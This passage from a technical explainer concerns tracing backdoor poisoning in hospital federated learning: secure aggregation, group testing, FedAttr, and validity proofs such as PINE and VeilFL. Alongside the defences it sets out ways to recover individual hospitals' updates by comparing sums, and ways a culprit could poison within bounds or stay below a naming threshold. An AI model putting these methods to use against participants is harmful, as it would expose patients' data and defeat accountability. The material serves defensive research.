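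Solanki did thousands of training runs on image, text and tabular data, using DP-SGD for the private models. The critical mass, meaning the smallest group that achieves a chosen level of success, rose as privacy became stricter. Solanki also derived a minimum level of success that a group can expect. This minimum falls as privacy becomes stricter, but a group with a better strategy might exceed it. The group's presence also made membership inference slightly less successful, so coordinated poisoning may not make it easier to find out whose records the model trained on.

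Large groups have trouble organising, and *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) mentions free-riding, in which people leave the work to others, as a classic difficulty. A hospital doesn't have this problem because it controls all its own records and can act as a whole group by itself. Record-level privacy may force it to tamper with more X-rays, but it needs an accomplice only if the critical mass exceeds the number it can supply.

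Contributor-level privacy can make accomplices necessary. With δ = 0, raising the probability of the backdoor from 0.1% to 50% takes at least seven hospitals at ε = 1, and at least 13 at ε = 0.5. At ε = 0.1, all 20 hospitals together could raise it to at most 0.74%, but the model would also learn almost nothing from honest data.

At ε = 1, a culprit who wanted a 50% chance of success would have to recruit at least six other hospitals. It would be difficult to recruit them without leaving messages, payments or witnesses.

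## How secure aggregation hides updates and how comparing sums reveals them

Secure aggregation gives an investigator only one sum of the hospitals' updates per round, which isn't enough to identify the hospital that planted the backdoor. But if the aggregator also obtains sums over different groups of hospitals, comparing the sums can reveal individual updates.

### Masks that cancel

Suppose that hospitals A, B and C have updates that each consist of a single number: 4, 7 and 1. Before sending anything, each pair of hospitals agrees on a random mask that the aggregator doesn't know. A and B choose 10, A and C choose −3, and B and C choose 5. In each pair, one hospital adds the mask and the other subtracts it:

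| Hospital | Update | Masks | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | + 10 − 3 | 11 |
| B | 7 | − 10 + 5 | 2 |
| C | 1 | + 3 − 5 | −1 |

Every mask appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the messages add up to 12, just as the updates do.

Real protocols use whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock. With a limit of 100, C's message becomes 99, and the total of 112 becomes 12. A's message of 11 could then contain an update of 4 with masks that add up to 7, or an update of 90 with masks that add up to 21. Both are equally likely, so no one can learn anything about the update from the message alone.

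A real update may have a million entries, and 20 hospitals form 190 pairs, so exchanging complete masks would take a lot of data. In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016), each pair instead agrees on a short seed, which both sides expand into the same long list of random-looking numbers. The hospitals can agree on seeds through the aggregator without revealing them, using the standard Diffie-Hellman key agreement method. With 1,024 participants and about a million 16-bit entries, each participant sent 1.73 times as much data as it would have without masks.

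*Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) applies the design to medical data. Each participant rounds its update to whole numbers and generates new keys in every round.

### When a hospital drops out

If C's connection fails after the hospitals have agreed on masks, the aggregator receives only 11 and 2, which add up to 13. The updates of A and B add up to 11. The extra 2 comes from the masks they share with C, −3 and 5, which no longer cancel.

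To prepare for dropouts, each hospital splits the key behind its masks into shares and gives one to every other hospital. Any t shares can rebuild the key, while fewer reveal nothing about it. If C drops out, the remaining hospitals send the aggregator their shares of C's key. The aggregator rebuilds the key, works out the leftover masks and subtracts them.

But C's message may just have been late. If it arrives now, the aggregator can remove C's masks from −1 and recover C's update, 1. A dishonest aggregator could do the same by pretending that C had dropped out.

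Bonawitz and colleagues prevent this with a second mask, which each hospital chooses by itself and splits into shares. If C's second mask is 20, it sends 19, and removing the pairwise masks gives 21, which still includes the second mask. The other hospitals then release shares of C's key if C dropped out, or shares of its second mask if it didn't, but never both.

Investigators could use the same shares. If the aggregator had kept the masked messages, t hospitals could agree to release both kinds of share for hospital 7, which would unmask its updates without its cooperation. But the hospitals would have to keep their shares after each round, and any t of them could then expose an innocent hospital in the same way.

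### Collusion and the size of the group

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) proves that an aggregator colluding with fewer than t participants learns only the sum of the others' updates. If fewer than t participants finish a round, the protocol stops without producing a sum. Raising t therefore protects against more colluding participants but makes failed rounds more likely.

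The right t also depends on how much the participants trust the aggregator. In the 2016 design, t must be more than half the participants if the aggregator follows the protocol. It rises to two-thirds if the aggregator might lie about who has dropped out, and to four-fifths if it can also read some participants' memory. For 20 hospitals, that means about 11, 14 and 16.

According to *LightSecAgg* (2021), this kind of protocol with N participants can withstand D dropouts and T colluders as long as N − D > T. Five dropouts and 14 colluders among 20 hospitals meet this condition, but the sum then includes only one honest hospital's update, which the colluders can work out.

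A consortium should therefore also require a minimum number of hospitals in every sum. If it wants at least five honest hospitals and expects up to three colluders, it should reject any sum that includes fewer than eight hospitals.

### What remains of the responsibility score

The aggregator needs each hospital's update to compute the responsibility score, but secure aggregation hides those updates. It still has the step size and the gradient of the incident's loss, because it knows the model at the start of every round.

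It can still compute the total score of all the hospitals. In the earlier example with two parameters and two rounds, the totals would be 4.2 for the incident and 0.8 for the unrelated input. Neither total identifies A, the culprit. FLForensics also needs separate updates to rescale each one to length 1, and it can't cluster hospitals when it has only one pair of totals.

The totals do show when the backdoor grew. In the example, the incident's total is 2 in the first round and 2.2 in the second. If the total was much lower in every round that hospital 7 missed, that would be some evidence against the hospital. But the model also changes from round to round, so comparing groups within the same round gives better evidence.

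### Subtracting one sum from another

Let S(W) be the sum of the updates from a group W. If hospital i is not in W, its update is

gᵢ = S(W and i) − S(W)

In the three-hospital example, the sum of all the updates is 12 and the sum for A and B is 11, so C's update is 1.

A minimum group size doesn't prevent this. Suppose every sum must cover at least two of the three hospitals. The sums are 11 for A and B, 5 for A and C, and 8 for B and C, so A's update is (11 + 5 − 8) / 2 = 4. The aggregator can find the other two updates the same way.

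An investigator can also subtract scores directly, because the score of a sum is the sum of the scores. In the first round of the earlier example, all three hospitals together score 2, while B and C together score 0, so A's score must be 2.

The aggregator can't obtain these extra sums from one run of the masking protocol, because the masks cancel only for one group. It has to run the protocol again, and the hospitals can refuse. A culprit can also cheat by sending a poisoned update for training and a harmless one for the comparison, unless a cryptographic proof ties both messages to the same update.

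Another difficulty is that the hospitals may no longer have their old updates after training. In that case, the aggregator would need to have collected the group sums during training, before anybody knew about the backdoor, and kept them in the training record.

### Testing overlapping groups

*FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2025) looks for malicious participants by testing the summed updates of overlapping groups. The idea comes from group testing, a 1940s technique that can find a few infected people by testing pooled samples instead of everyone separately.

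The 20 hospitals could form a grid with four rows and five columns. The aggregator would get nine sums, one for each row of five hospitals and one for each column of four. It would apply each sum to the model and test the result. If hospital 7 is the only culprit and every test is correct, only its row and its column fail, and hospital 7 is the only hospital in both. With two culprits in different rows and columns, two rows and two columns fail, which leaves four suspects.

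The tests can also be wrong. If each has a 5% chance of error, independently of the others, all nine will be correct only 63% of the time. If there is one culprit, and one row fails but every column passes, the most likely explanation is a single error in a column test, so all five hospitals in that row are equally suspect.

FedGT handles such errors with a decoding step adapted from error-correcting codes, which recover messages from damaged signals. For each participant, it computes

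Lᵢ = ln(Pr[test results | i is honest] / Pr[test results | i is malicious])

A low value makes the participant more suspect. The calculation covers every possible set of culprits, assumes a 5% error rate for each test, and estimates the number of culprits from the number of groups that passed. Fifteen participants give 32,768 possible sets, but the decoding algorithm can work without listing them one by one.

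Two rules turn these values into accusations. The counting rule flags as many participants as the estimated number of culprits, starting with the lowest Lᵢ. The threshold rule flags everyone below a cutoff chosen to balance missed culprits against false accusations.

Xhemrishi and colleagues mostly worked with 15 participants in eight groups of four. If every group contains a culprit, all the tests should fail, and the method may flag everybody. They chose the groups to keep the chance of this at or below 20% with up to five culprits.

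They also prove how much privacy the groups preserve. The aggregator can add, subtract or multiply the sums, so privacy depends on the smallest number of participants in any combination it can form. This number is four for their eight groups, which gives the same protection as secure aggregation with four participants. It is also four for the 20-hospital grid, compared with 20 for a single sum over everyone. Three hospitals in one column could therefore collude with the aggregator to expose the fourth's update.

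### How often the group tests go wrong

The aggregator uses 100 images of its own to measure how well each group's model recognises the class under attack. It also reduces the relevant weights in each model's last layer to a single number that captures most of the variation between groups. It then clusters the groups by these two values. Groups in the cluster with the best average performance pass, and the rest fail.

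The experiments used handwritten digits, the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and ISIC2019, a medical dataset of skin lesion images. In the ISIC2019 experiments, malicious participants relabelled melanomas as moles. The aggregator ran the group tests only once, in the first or fifth round.

The individual tests were wrong 5.4% of the time for digits, 9.2% for CIFAR-10 and 19.5% for skin images. If the errors were independent, all eight skin-image tests would be correct only 18% of the time.

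The combined errors were large enough to matter when accusing a participant. Xhemrishi and colleagues report the average of two rates, missed culprits and false accusations, each as a share of all participants. Their figures imply that the counting rule misjudged an average of 2.4 to 2.6 of the 15 participants, depending on the dataset, and the threshold rule misjudged 3.2 to 5.9.

Even so, removing the flagged participants weakened the attacks. Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues (2023), in an earlier version of *FedGT*, list how often the final model gave the attacker's chosen label to images from the targeted class:

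| Dataset | Culprits among 15 | No defence | Counting rule | Threshold rule | All culprits known and removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 5.7% | 4.8% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 38.4% | 18.6% | 5.3% | 3.7% |
| Skin images | 1 | 25.4% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 21.7% |
| Skin images | 5 | 38.7% | 22.7% | 17.7% | 20.0% |

For skin images, the threshold rule did better than removing exactly the culprits, because it also removed honest participants whose unusual data pushed the model towards the wrong answer. It would therefore be a dangerous way to assign blame. With five culprits, the threshold rule also lowered the model's average accuracy across lesion types from 60% to 55%.

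A larger test had 30 participants, six of them malicious, in 12 groups of six. The threshold rule kept the targeted attack close to the level achieved by removing all six malicious participants. No combination of these sums involves fewer than six participants.

None of these attacks used a trigger. A group whose model misses only tumours marked with a white square would still do well on ordinary X-rays, so it would probably pass the test described above. But FedGT can work with other tests. If the aggregator had saved the group sums, an investigator could later score them against a reported incident.

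### Estimating one update from many sums

*FedAttr*, the method for finding participants who trained on watermarked documents, also compares sums over different groups. It estimates each participant's update from several pairs of sums, where one sum in each pair includes the participant and the other does not.

Suppose the participant's update is 4 and four others have updates of 7, 1, 3 and 5. The first pair of sums might be 4 + 7 + 1 = 12 and 3 + 1 = 4, a difference of 8. The second might be 4 + 3 + 5 = 12 and 7 + 5 = 12, a difference of 0. The average difference is 4, which happens to equal the participant's update.

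In general, the estimate is

ĝᵢ = gᵢ + Σⱼ aⱼ gⱼ

where the sum runs over the other participants. Here aⱼ is the share of groups with participant i that also contain j, minus the share of groups without i that contain j. The aggregator draws the groups at random, so each aⱼ averages zero and the estimate is correct on average. More pairs make it more precise.

In the small example every aⱼ is zero, so the estimate reveals the update exactly. FedAttr tries to prevent this by computing c, the sum of the squared aⱼ, and drawing new groups if c is less than half its expected value. In the main experiment the expected value was 0.89. At that value, if the participants' updates vary independently and by the same amount, the other participants add noise about 0.94 times as large as the variation in one update.

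The next step is to look for the watermark. To remove the traces left by earlier rounds, FedAttr subtracts the current model's score:

zᵢ = score(model + ĝᵢ) − score(model)

Finally, it adds each participant's results from T rounds, divides the sum by √T and flags any participant whose score exceeds 4. In one set of measurements, participants with watermarked documents averaged at least 3.3 per round, while honest participants stayed within 1.2 of zero. Over five rounds, this gives scores of at least 7.4 for the first group and at most 2.7 for the second.

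A fixed threshold of 4 would be risky in longer training. An honest participant with a small but steady bias of 0.4 per round would have a total of only 0.9 after five rounds but would reach 4 after 100. A consortium training for 100 rounds would have to set its own threshold, preferably after measuring how honest members score.

### Results when participants follow the protocol

In the main experiment, ten participants fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion parameters for five rounds. Watermarked documents made up 20% of the training data of three participants. FedAttr detected all three and flagged nobody else, with two kinds of watermark and two ways of combining updates.

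Across three runs in each of these four settings, the method made no false accusations in 84 chances. If the chances were independent, the true rate could still be as high as 3.5%. The paper also proves an upper limit on the false accusation rate, but that limit is about 30% when calculated from the measured values above, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem.

Further tests varied the conditions:

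| Condition | Detection rate | False accusation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Main setting | 100% | 0% |
| 100 participants | 100% | 0% |
| Two pairs of sums instead of five | 100% | 29% |
| Data moderately uneven | 100% | 0% |
| Data very uneven | 67% | 0% |
| Data very uneven, ten rounds instead of five | 100% | 0% |
| Data extremely uneven | 67% | 11% |

When participants' data differ strongly, their updates also differ strongly, and the other participants' updates add more noise to each estimate. More rounds can compensate, as the table shows for very uneven data. Specialised hospitals could easily have data this uneven.

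*FedAttr* also tested FLForensics on the same task and gave it the participants' separate updates. In its original form, FLForensics flagged nobody because its clustering step fails with only ten participants. With a different clustering algorithm, it detected 33% to 100% of the participants with watermarked documents and wrongly flagged about 19% to 24% of the others. The comparison is unfair to FLForensics in one respect, because it was designed to trace attacks and this task involved none.

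FedAttr's experiments don't establish how well it would work against poisoners. All the participants follow the protocol, and the ones it is meant to identify have broken a licence by using certain documents. They don't attack only in some rounds, disguise their updates or send different updates for different sums. The method also relies on a known watermark, whereas nobody but the attacker knows a backdoor's trigger until an incident reveals it.

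In the experiment, the 500 sums and the scoring added only 6.3% to the training time. For 20 hospitals and 100 rounds, the same scheme would need 20,000 sums. If each sum required its own run of the masking protocol, every hospital would send about 55 masked updates per round instead of one.

### What ordinary sums already reveal

Even a single sum per round can reveal information about the participants' data. Bonawitz and colleagues give the example of a keyboard that learns to predict the next word. Some parameters change only if a participant has typed a particular word, so the sum shows that somebody typed it, but not who.

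In *Secure Aggregation Is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*, Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024) studied an aggregator that tries to tell which of two possible updates a participant sent. They found that secure aggregation offers only weak protection against this, even in a single round, because an update with many entries is hard to hide by adding other updates to it.

Pejó and Biczók (2020), in *Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, ranked participants' data quality by comparing how much the model improved in rounds with different participants. Such a ranking could help an investigator find a hospital with mislabelled X-rays, but it could also embarrass an honest hospital with poor equipment.

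In *SRATTA* (2023), Marchand, Loeb and colleagues recovered individual training samples from the sums and worked out which samples came from the same participant. Their attack applies to models whose first layer is fully connected, meaning every input feeds into every neuron in that layer.

Larger groups still help, and Xhemrishi and colleagues cite evidence that adding up even a few participants' models makes their data much harder to reconstruct. But a consortium can't assume that a sum is harmless just because it covers several hospitals.

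### How much the comparisons leak

*FedAttr* proves a limit on how much one estimate can reveal about the participant's real update. With N other participants in each group, the leakage is at most

(d/2) · log(1 + 1/(aN)) + C · d/(aN)

Here d is the number of independent directions in which updates vary, and C is a constant that depends on the distribution of the updates. FedAttr requires c to be at least aN, where the factor a depends on the number of participants and the number of pairs of sums.

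The theorem assumes that all participants' data come from the same distribution, which would not be true of hospitals that specialise. It also assumes that, after suitable rescaling, the entries of an update are independent and rarely take extreme values.

The limit is also fairly loose. In the main experiment aN is 0.44, so the first term alone allows 0.85 bits for each direction. With a million directions, that is roughly 100 kilobytes of information about one hospital's update in one round. Using more pairs gives the investigator a more precise estimate but also raises the limit on leakage.

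More importantly, the theorem covers one estimate for one participant in one round, but the aggregator sees much more. In the main experiment, it received 100 sums per round over only ten participants. It knew which participants were in each group, so it had 100 equations for ten unknown updates and could almost certainly have solved for all of them exactly. Every sum covered at least five participants, as the rules required, but this wouldn't have stopped a curious aggregator from recovering individual updates.

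The owner of the watermarked documents does the scoring and receives ten estimates per round. If the owner also learned which groups the aggregator had used, those ten estimates would usually be enough to solve for the ten updates.

### Limiting the number of sums

An investigator and a curious aggregator can make the same comparisons, so a consortium that wants to allow some tracing has to count the sums the aggregator requests and limit which ones it can request.

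FedGT's privacy result suggests a rule in which the consortium chooses a number r and forbids any set of sums that someone could combine into a result involving fewer than r hospitals. Before joining a new sum, each hospital's software would check it together with all the earlier sums from that round. Checking each sum separately would miss forbidden combinations, as the example with A, B and C showed.

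The rule also limits the number of independent sums, meaning sums where none can be calculated from the others. With k independent sums, some combination always cancels out k − 1 hospitals, leaving at most 21 − k of the 20. The consortium can therefore allow at most 17 independent sums per round for r = 4, and at most 11 for r = 10. A bad choice of groups can break the rule with far fewer sums, since two sums that differ by one hospital reveal that hospital's update.

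If some hospitals might collude with the aggregator, the consortium should raise r by the number of hospitals that might do so. It should also limit comparisons between rounds. If hospital 7 misses a round and the other hospitals' updates change little, subtracting that round's sum from the previous round's gives a rough estimate of hospital 7's update, even though each round produced only one sum.

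Noise can reduce what each comparison reveals, but it has to be strong enough to protect the smallest group of updates that a comparison can isolate. If each hospital adds only a small share of the noise and the hospitals reuse the same noisy updates, subtracting one sum from another can leave hospital 7's update protected only by its own share. The privacy calculation must then count every sum, not just the one that updates the model.

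The hospitals shouldn't leave these checks to the aggregator, since the checks are meant to restrain it. Xhemrishi and colleagues suggest fixing the groups before training and showing them to all participants. Each hospital could then refuse any request for a sum over a different group, and keep a log of the sums it joined.

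## Proofs that updates obey the rules and identification of violators

Under secure aggregation, the aggregator cannot check whether hospital 7 clipped its update. If the hospital sends an update that is 10 times too long, the sum does not show who sent it. A validity proof makes this check possible by proving cryptographically that a hidden update satisfies a stated rule, such as a maximum length. If the proof fails, the consortium knows which message broke the rule and does not have to read any update or compute a responsibility score.

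### Why clipping needs a proof

Differential privacy scales its noise to the clipping bound C, so the guarantee fails for a hospital that skips clipping. Suppose σ = 20, which gives μ = 1 over 100 rounds if every hospital clips, but hospital 7 sends unclipped updates of length 10C. Replacing one of them with an honest update can change the sum by up to 11C instead of 2C, so μ for hospital 7 rises to 5.5. At a false accusation rate of 1%, the limit on detecting it from the released model rises from 9.2% to 99.9%. Skipping clipping therefore makes hospital 7 easier to catch in principle, but it also removes its own patients' protection and lets it push the model 10 times as far. The other hospitals keep their guarantee because they clipped their own updates and the noise is still present. If hospital 7 also leaves out its share of the noise, everybody's guarantee weakens.

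Many designs trust participants to clip their updates. *An Adaptive Gradient Clipping and Noise Injection Mechanism* (2026) combines differential privacy with secure aggregation but assumes that all participants follow the protocol. *Distributed HDMM* (2025), a protocol for private statistics, relies on separate systems to check inputs.

The check on an update's length works best before anyone adds noise, because noise hides the length. The hospitals can prove the length of their clipped updates and let the servers add the noise. The servers would then need to prove that they drew the noise honestly, since Sun and He warn that a dishonest server could draw correlated noise.

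### From shares to a verdict

PINE, a system by Rothblum, Omri and colleagues (2023), replaces the single aggregator with two servers that must not collude. Suppose, for example, that an update is the pair of whole numbers (3, 2) and its squared length may be at most 25. All arithmetic wraps around at 101.

The hospital sends random numbers, say (40, 77), to the first server and (64, 26) to the second. The two shares add up to (104, 103), which wraps around to (3, 2). Either share alone is random and reveals nothing. The servers now have to confirm that 3² + 2² = 13 is at most 25 without learning the 3, the 2 or the 13:

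1. The hospital writes 13 in binary, along with 12, the amount left before the bound. It sends each server shares of all the bits.
2. The servers check that the two binary numbers add up to 25. Neither number can be negative, so the first can't exceed 25.
3. They check that every supposed bit v satisfies v² − v = 0, which is true only of 0 and 1, and that the first binary number equals the sum of the squared entries. To save work, they combine these equations into one using random weights. If any equation is false, the combination is almost certainly false too.

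These steps have a loophole. The squares of (10, 1) add up to 101, which wraps around to 0, so this update would pass despite being twice as long as the rule allows. PINE's main contribution is a low-overhead test for such wraparound. It multiplies each entry by a random −1, 0 or 1, choosing 0 half the time, and adds up the results. For (3, 2), the total always lies between −5 and 5. For (10, 1), the total falls in that range only when the first multiplier is 0, which happens half the time.

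The same contrast holds for long updates. If the squared length is at most B, the total exceeds α√B in size with probability at most 2e^(−α²). If the squares have wrapped around, Rothblum and colleagues prove that the total stays within that range at most half the time, provided the numbers wrap around at a large enough value. The protocol repeats the test r times and requires three quarters of the repetitions to succeed, so a cheater's chance of passing is at most e^(−r/8), or less than 4 in a million for r = 100. The servers learn only that enough repetitions succeeded, because knowing which ones failed would reveal something about the update.

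In the version for practical use, the hospital computes the random choices by hashing the data it is about to send, so it needs only one message to each server. The servers then exchange short messages and reach the same verdict. If they accept the update, each adds its share to a running total; otherwise, they leave the update out. At the end of the round, they combine their totals to get the sum of the accepted updates.

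The proof adds 0.49% to the data a hospital sends for a million parameters, and 22% for 10,000. Earlier exact methods added more than 1,500%, and an approximate method with less overhead could accept updates 50 times longer than the bound.

A dishonest server can't read the updates as long as the other server is honest, but the verdict on whether the updates obey the rules is reliable only if both are honest. *SCIF* (Su, Bangalore and colleagues) points out that several related protocols mainly guarantee privacy, not the validity of inputs, when servers are malicious.

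### Checking updates with one server

A consortium that can't find two independent servers could use ACORN (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023), which uses one server and hides each update with masks that cancel in the sum. Each participant commits to its update and proves that the update is within the bound. But a participant could also spoil the sum by using a mask that doesn't match its partner's, so the masks need checking too.

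ACORN has two versions. In ACORN-detect, the server can detect cheating but has to abandon the round. In ACORN-robust, both members of a pair commit to the mask they share. If the commitments differ, the server can find the cheater and remove its contribution, provided that one of the two is honest. The number of message rounds this takes grows with the logarithm of the number of participants. A later system, *Armadillo*, keeps the number of message rounds constant.

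With 1,000 participants and about 262,000 parameters, each participant in ACORN-robust sends 1.35 MB, compared with 0.7 MB for an unprotected update. This assumes that up to 5% of participants drop out and up to 5% cheat. If up to a third drop out and up to a third cheat, each participant sends 14 MB. Bell and colleagues prove that ACORN-robust is secure only if the server follows the protocol.

In both PINE and ACORN, the servers can normally identify the sender of each message. If hospital 7's proof fails, they can therefore trace the failure to hospital 7, even if the model is strongly private and the updates are never revealed.

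### Excluding a member without naming it

That no longer works if the hospitals take part under pseudonyms that change every round, because a hospital whose update fails the check could return under a new one. WhiteCloak (Lu, Cui and Lu, 2026), an extension of ACORN, keeps such a hospital out without revealing who it is.

Each hospital registers a secret identity i with an issuer. In every round it picks a random number ξ and computes its pseudonym from i and ξ with a function that nobody can reverse. If the hospital breaks a rule, the server puts the pseudonym and its ξ on a blacklist. Before joining a round, every hospital has to prove three things about the same hidden identity:

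- The issuer has registered it.
- The hospital computed its new pseudonym from it.
- Combined with any ξ on the blacklist, it doesn't produce the pseudonym listed there.

A banned hospital can't prove the third statement because its identity produces one of the listed pseudonyms. When an honest hospital proves it, the server learns only that the hospital isn't banned.

To allow for mistakes, WhiteCloak has q levels of blacklist. A first violation puts the pseudonym on level 1, a second on level 2, and only level q leads to a ban. Bans can expire, and participants can appeal. The consortium can also adjust the tolerance:

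new q = q + a · (observed false positive rate − target rate)

With a = 50, an observed rate of 3% and a target of 1%, q rises by one. But the formula depends on how many flagged participants were innocent, which may be hard to find out when nobody knows who they are.

Lu and colleagues measured the overhead with 500 participants, 25 of them banned:

| Task | Parameters | Time per round with ACORN | Time per round with WhiteCloak |
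|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 19,000 | 6.65 s | 8.07 s |
| Predicting Shakespeare's text | 818,000 | 519.92 s | 521.69 s |

The time WhiteCloak adds hardly depends on model size because its extra proofs concern identities, not updates. In the Shakespeare task, it also added 35.68 KB of data, about 0.1% of ACORN's total.

The server must follow the protocol, because a malicious one could mark honest participants as cheats. Lu and colleagues suggest a shared record of all checks as a remedy. In a hospital consortium, WhiteCloak stops the offender from taking part, but nobody can inspect the offender's X-rays, warn its patients or help it fix a software bug.

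### Linking faults before naming anyone

VeilFL, which Mishra, Abidin and Preneel (2026) built on PINE, can eventually identify violators. It recognises two kinds of fault, a rejected length proof and more than one submission by the same member in a round. It first links several faults to the same unknown member, and only then allows anyone to identify that member.

The system works with numbers that anyone can raise to a power, although recovering the exponent from the result is infeasible. Each hospital chooses a secret exponent u, and VeilFL uses it in three ways:

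- **The pseudonym for a round is N = h^u.** The base h changes every round. Two submissions from one hospital in the same round therefore share a pseudonym, while its pseudonyms in different rounds look unrelated.
- **The tracing handle is U = g^u.** The base g stays the same, so U links a hospital's faults across rounds. Each submission contains U only in encrypted form.
- **The directory handle is J = K^u.** The issuer stores J next to the hospital's name at registration. Here K = g^κ, and a committee holds the secret κ in shares.

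When the hospital submits an update, it proves that it holds a valid credential and that the credential, the pseudonym and the encrypted handle are all based on the same u. The proof also covers a hash of each PINE message, so the hospital can't combine one member's credential with another member's update.

If PINE rejects the update, both aggregators sign a record of the rejection and send it to a public log. A tracing committee then performs the first opening by decrypting U, and the log records one fault against U. The hospital remains anonymous because U doesn't appear in the issuer's directory.

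Once the log shows q faults for the same U, a separate identification committee can perform the second opening. It raises U to the power κ:

U^κ = (g^u)^κ = (g^κ)^u = K^u = J

The issuer looks up J and finds the name. Submissions that pass the checks never go through either opening.

Creating a submission took a median of 2.11 milliseconds and verifying it took 3.01, or 1.86 each when the program checked 1,000 together. At 3.01 milliseconds each, verifying all 2,000 submissions from 20 hospitals over 100 rounds would take a server only about six seconds. With committees in which any two of three members can act, the openings took 1.85 and 1.80 milliseconds. With five of nine, they took 3.97 and 4.27. The public part of a submission is 608 bytes, and VeilFL adds 1,248 bytes across the two servers. These figures leave out PINE's own computation and data, as well as network delays.

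The consortium's bigger problem is finding enough people to trust:

| Party | What VeilFL assumes | What a breach could allow |
|---|---|---|
| The two aggregators | They follow the protocol and don't collude | Reading updates, or signing false rejections |
| Tracing committee | Too few dishonest members to decrypt a handle | Linking a hospital's ordinary submissions |
| Identification committee | Too few dishonest members to compute J, and no members in common with the tracing committee | With the issuer's help, naming a hospital after one fault |
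| Issuer | It follows the rules for credentials and the directory | Giving one hospital several credentials |
| Public log | Everyone sees the same complete record | Hiding or inventing faults |

No one can repeat PINE's check from the log alone, because the log doesn't contain the private messages. A hospital that disputes a rejection therefore has only the two aggregators' signatures to argue against. The threshold q is also not enforced mathematically, and depends on honest committee members refusing to act until the log shows enough faults. If any two of three members can act, two dishonest members can bypass the threshold. Two committees of nine would be safer but would need 18 different people.

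### How many faults should reveal a name?

Mishra and colleagues require several faults because a software bug or an outdated setting can make an update exceed the bound by accident. PINE itself is an unlikely cause. An honest hospital's proof can occasionally fail, but the hospital notices this before sending anything, so VeilFL records no fault.

Suppose each honest hospital has a 1% chance of a fault in each of 100 rounds, independently of the others. With q = 3, the probability that it has at least three faults is

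1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ − 100 · 0.01 · 0.99⁹⁹ − 4,950 · 0.01² · 0.99⁹⁸ ≈ 7.9%

The table compares this with other thresholds. It also shows what happens to a culprit whose updates break the rule in a random 10% of rounds:

| q | A given honest hospital named | At least one of 19 honest hospitals named | Culprit named within 100 rounds | Average wait for the culprit's name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 10 rounds |
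| 2 | 26% | 99.7% | Almost 100% | 20 rounds |
| 3 | 7.9% | 79% | 99.8% | 30 rounds |
| 4 | 1.8% | 30% | 99% | 40 rounds |
| 6 | 0.05% | 1% | 94% | 60 rounds |

A threshold of q = 3 protects any particular hospital fairly well, but the consortium would still probably name an innocent one. Raising q to 6 cuts that risk to 1% and doubles the wait. The longer wait does little harm to the model because the servers leave out every rejected update. This is a good reason to choose a high threshold.

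A fixed threshold becomes less safe as training goes on. After 1,000 rounds, 99.7% of honest hospitals would have at least three faults. The consortium could start a new count every 100 rounds, which VeilFL allows through a new policy record. It should first measure the real fault rate, since faults are unlikely to be independent. A hospital with one faulty software update could fail every round and quickly reach any threshold without malicious behavior.

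A careful culprit can also remain anonymous by stopping after q − 1 faults, though it has little reason to break the rule at all.

### Poison within the bound

A hospital passes every length check if it trains normally on doctored X-rays or invents an update of length C or less. Mishra and colleagues exclude such harmful updates from the threats VeilFL addresses, and Rothblum and colleagues acknowledge that no method can completely prevent poisoning.

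Length limits still make attacks harder. Bell and colleagues review several experiments in which these limits weakened backdoors, especially those that relied on scaling up an update. But in one of the studies, attackers who persisted over many rounds could still make a model misclassify rare kinds of input. In a hospital consortium, these might be X-rays of an unusual tumour.

If someone then discovers the white-square backdoor, VeilFL's log may contain nothing about the culprit. The log could also mislead an investigator, because the only hospital with recorded faults might be the one with buggy software. The servers rejected that hospital's rule-breaking updates, so those updates can't have caused the backdoor.

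VeilFL's rules also prevent the committees from identifying the senders of accepted updates after an incident. The encrypted handles would make this technically possible if somebody had kept the submissions. A consortium that wants this option would have to add it to the committees' rules before training, and its members would then have weaker anonymity than VeilFL promises.

### Proving more than length

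Other proofs cover properties closer to what the consortium cares about. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes a scheme in which participants prove how well their local models perform. Such proofs could filter out useless updates, but a backdoored model would pass because it performs well on ordinary X-rays.

In *Preserving Privacy and Security in Federated Learning*, Nguyen and Thai (2022) have each participant prove that its hidden model passes a backdoor test. The test assumes that a backdoor uses neurons that are inactive on normal inputs. It removes the least active neuron and measures accuracy again. If accuracy drops by more than a set amount, even that neuron was useful, and the test treats the model as clean.

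For a small network that recognises handwritten digits, creating a proof took about seven minutes, and checking proofs from 100 participants took about three and a half. A false proof still had a 3% chance of passing. This is too high because participants compute the random challenge themselves by hashing, so a cheater could retry in private and would need about 33 attempts on average. The error shrinks by a third with each repetition, so matching the 2⁻⁵⁰ used in PINE's cost figures would take 86 repetitions and more than an hour per proof. The test itself can also be wrong, and an attacker who knows it could try to train a backdoor that keeps all its neurons active.

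A participant can instead prove that it trained correctly on a dataset it has committed to. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) describes such proofs of training, which reveal nothing else about the data or the model. They would catch an invented update but not doctored X-rays, because the hospital can commit to those and train on them correctly. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) raises this problem for a proof of differentially private training in which the prover also chooses the data.

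It suggests having trusted, independent parties sign the records, so the proof can show that every record has a valid signature. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) takes a similar approach for language models, with a proof that fails if somebody swaps in a record the agreed policy doesn't allow. In the hospital example, the X-ray machine could sign each image and the radiologist could sign the diagnosis. Pasting a white square into an image or changing a label afterwards would invalidate a signature. But the signatures would still be valid if the radiologist signed false diagnoses, or if a technician placed a small marker on the machine before taking the X-ray.

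## Tracing while the data stay hidden and publishing the result

A culprit who follows every rule passes the checks on length and procedure, so an investigator still needs responsibility scores. Jia and colleagues compute these scores from updates that the server can read. With secure multi-party computation, several servers can compute similar scores without any server reading an update or a patient record.

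In UTrace, the system by Rose and colleagues, each of the 20 hospitals would split its X-rays and labels into random shares and send one to each server instead of training locally. The servers train the model on the shares and also keep the training record as shares. When somebody reports an incident, the servers compute the scores and reveal only the result.

### Arithmetic on shares

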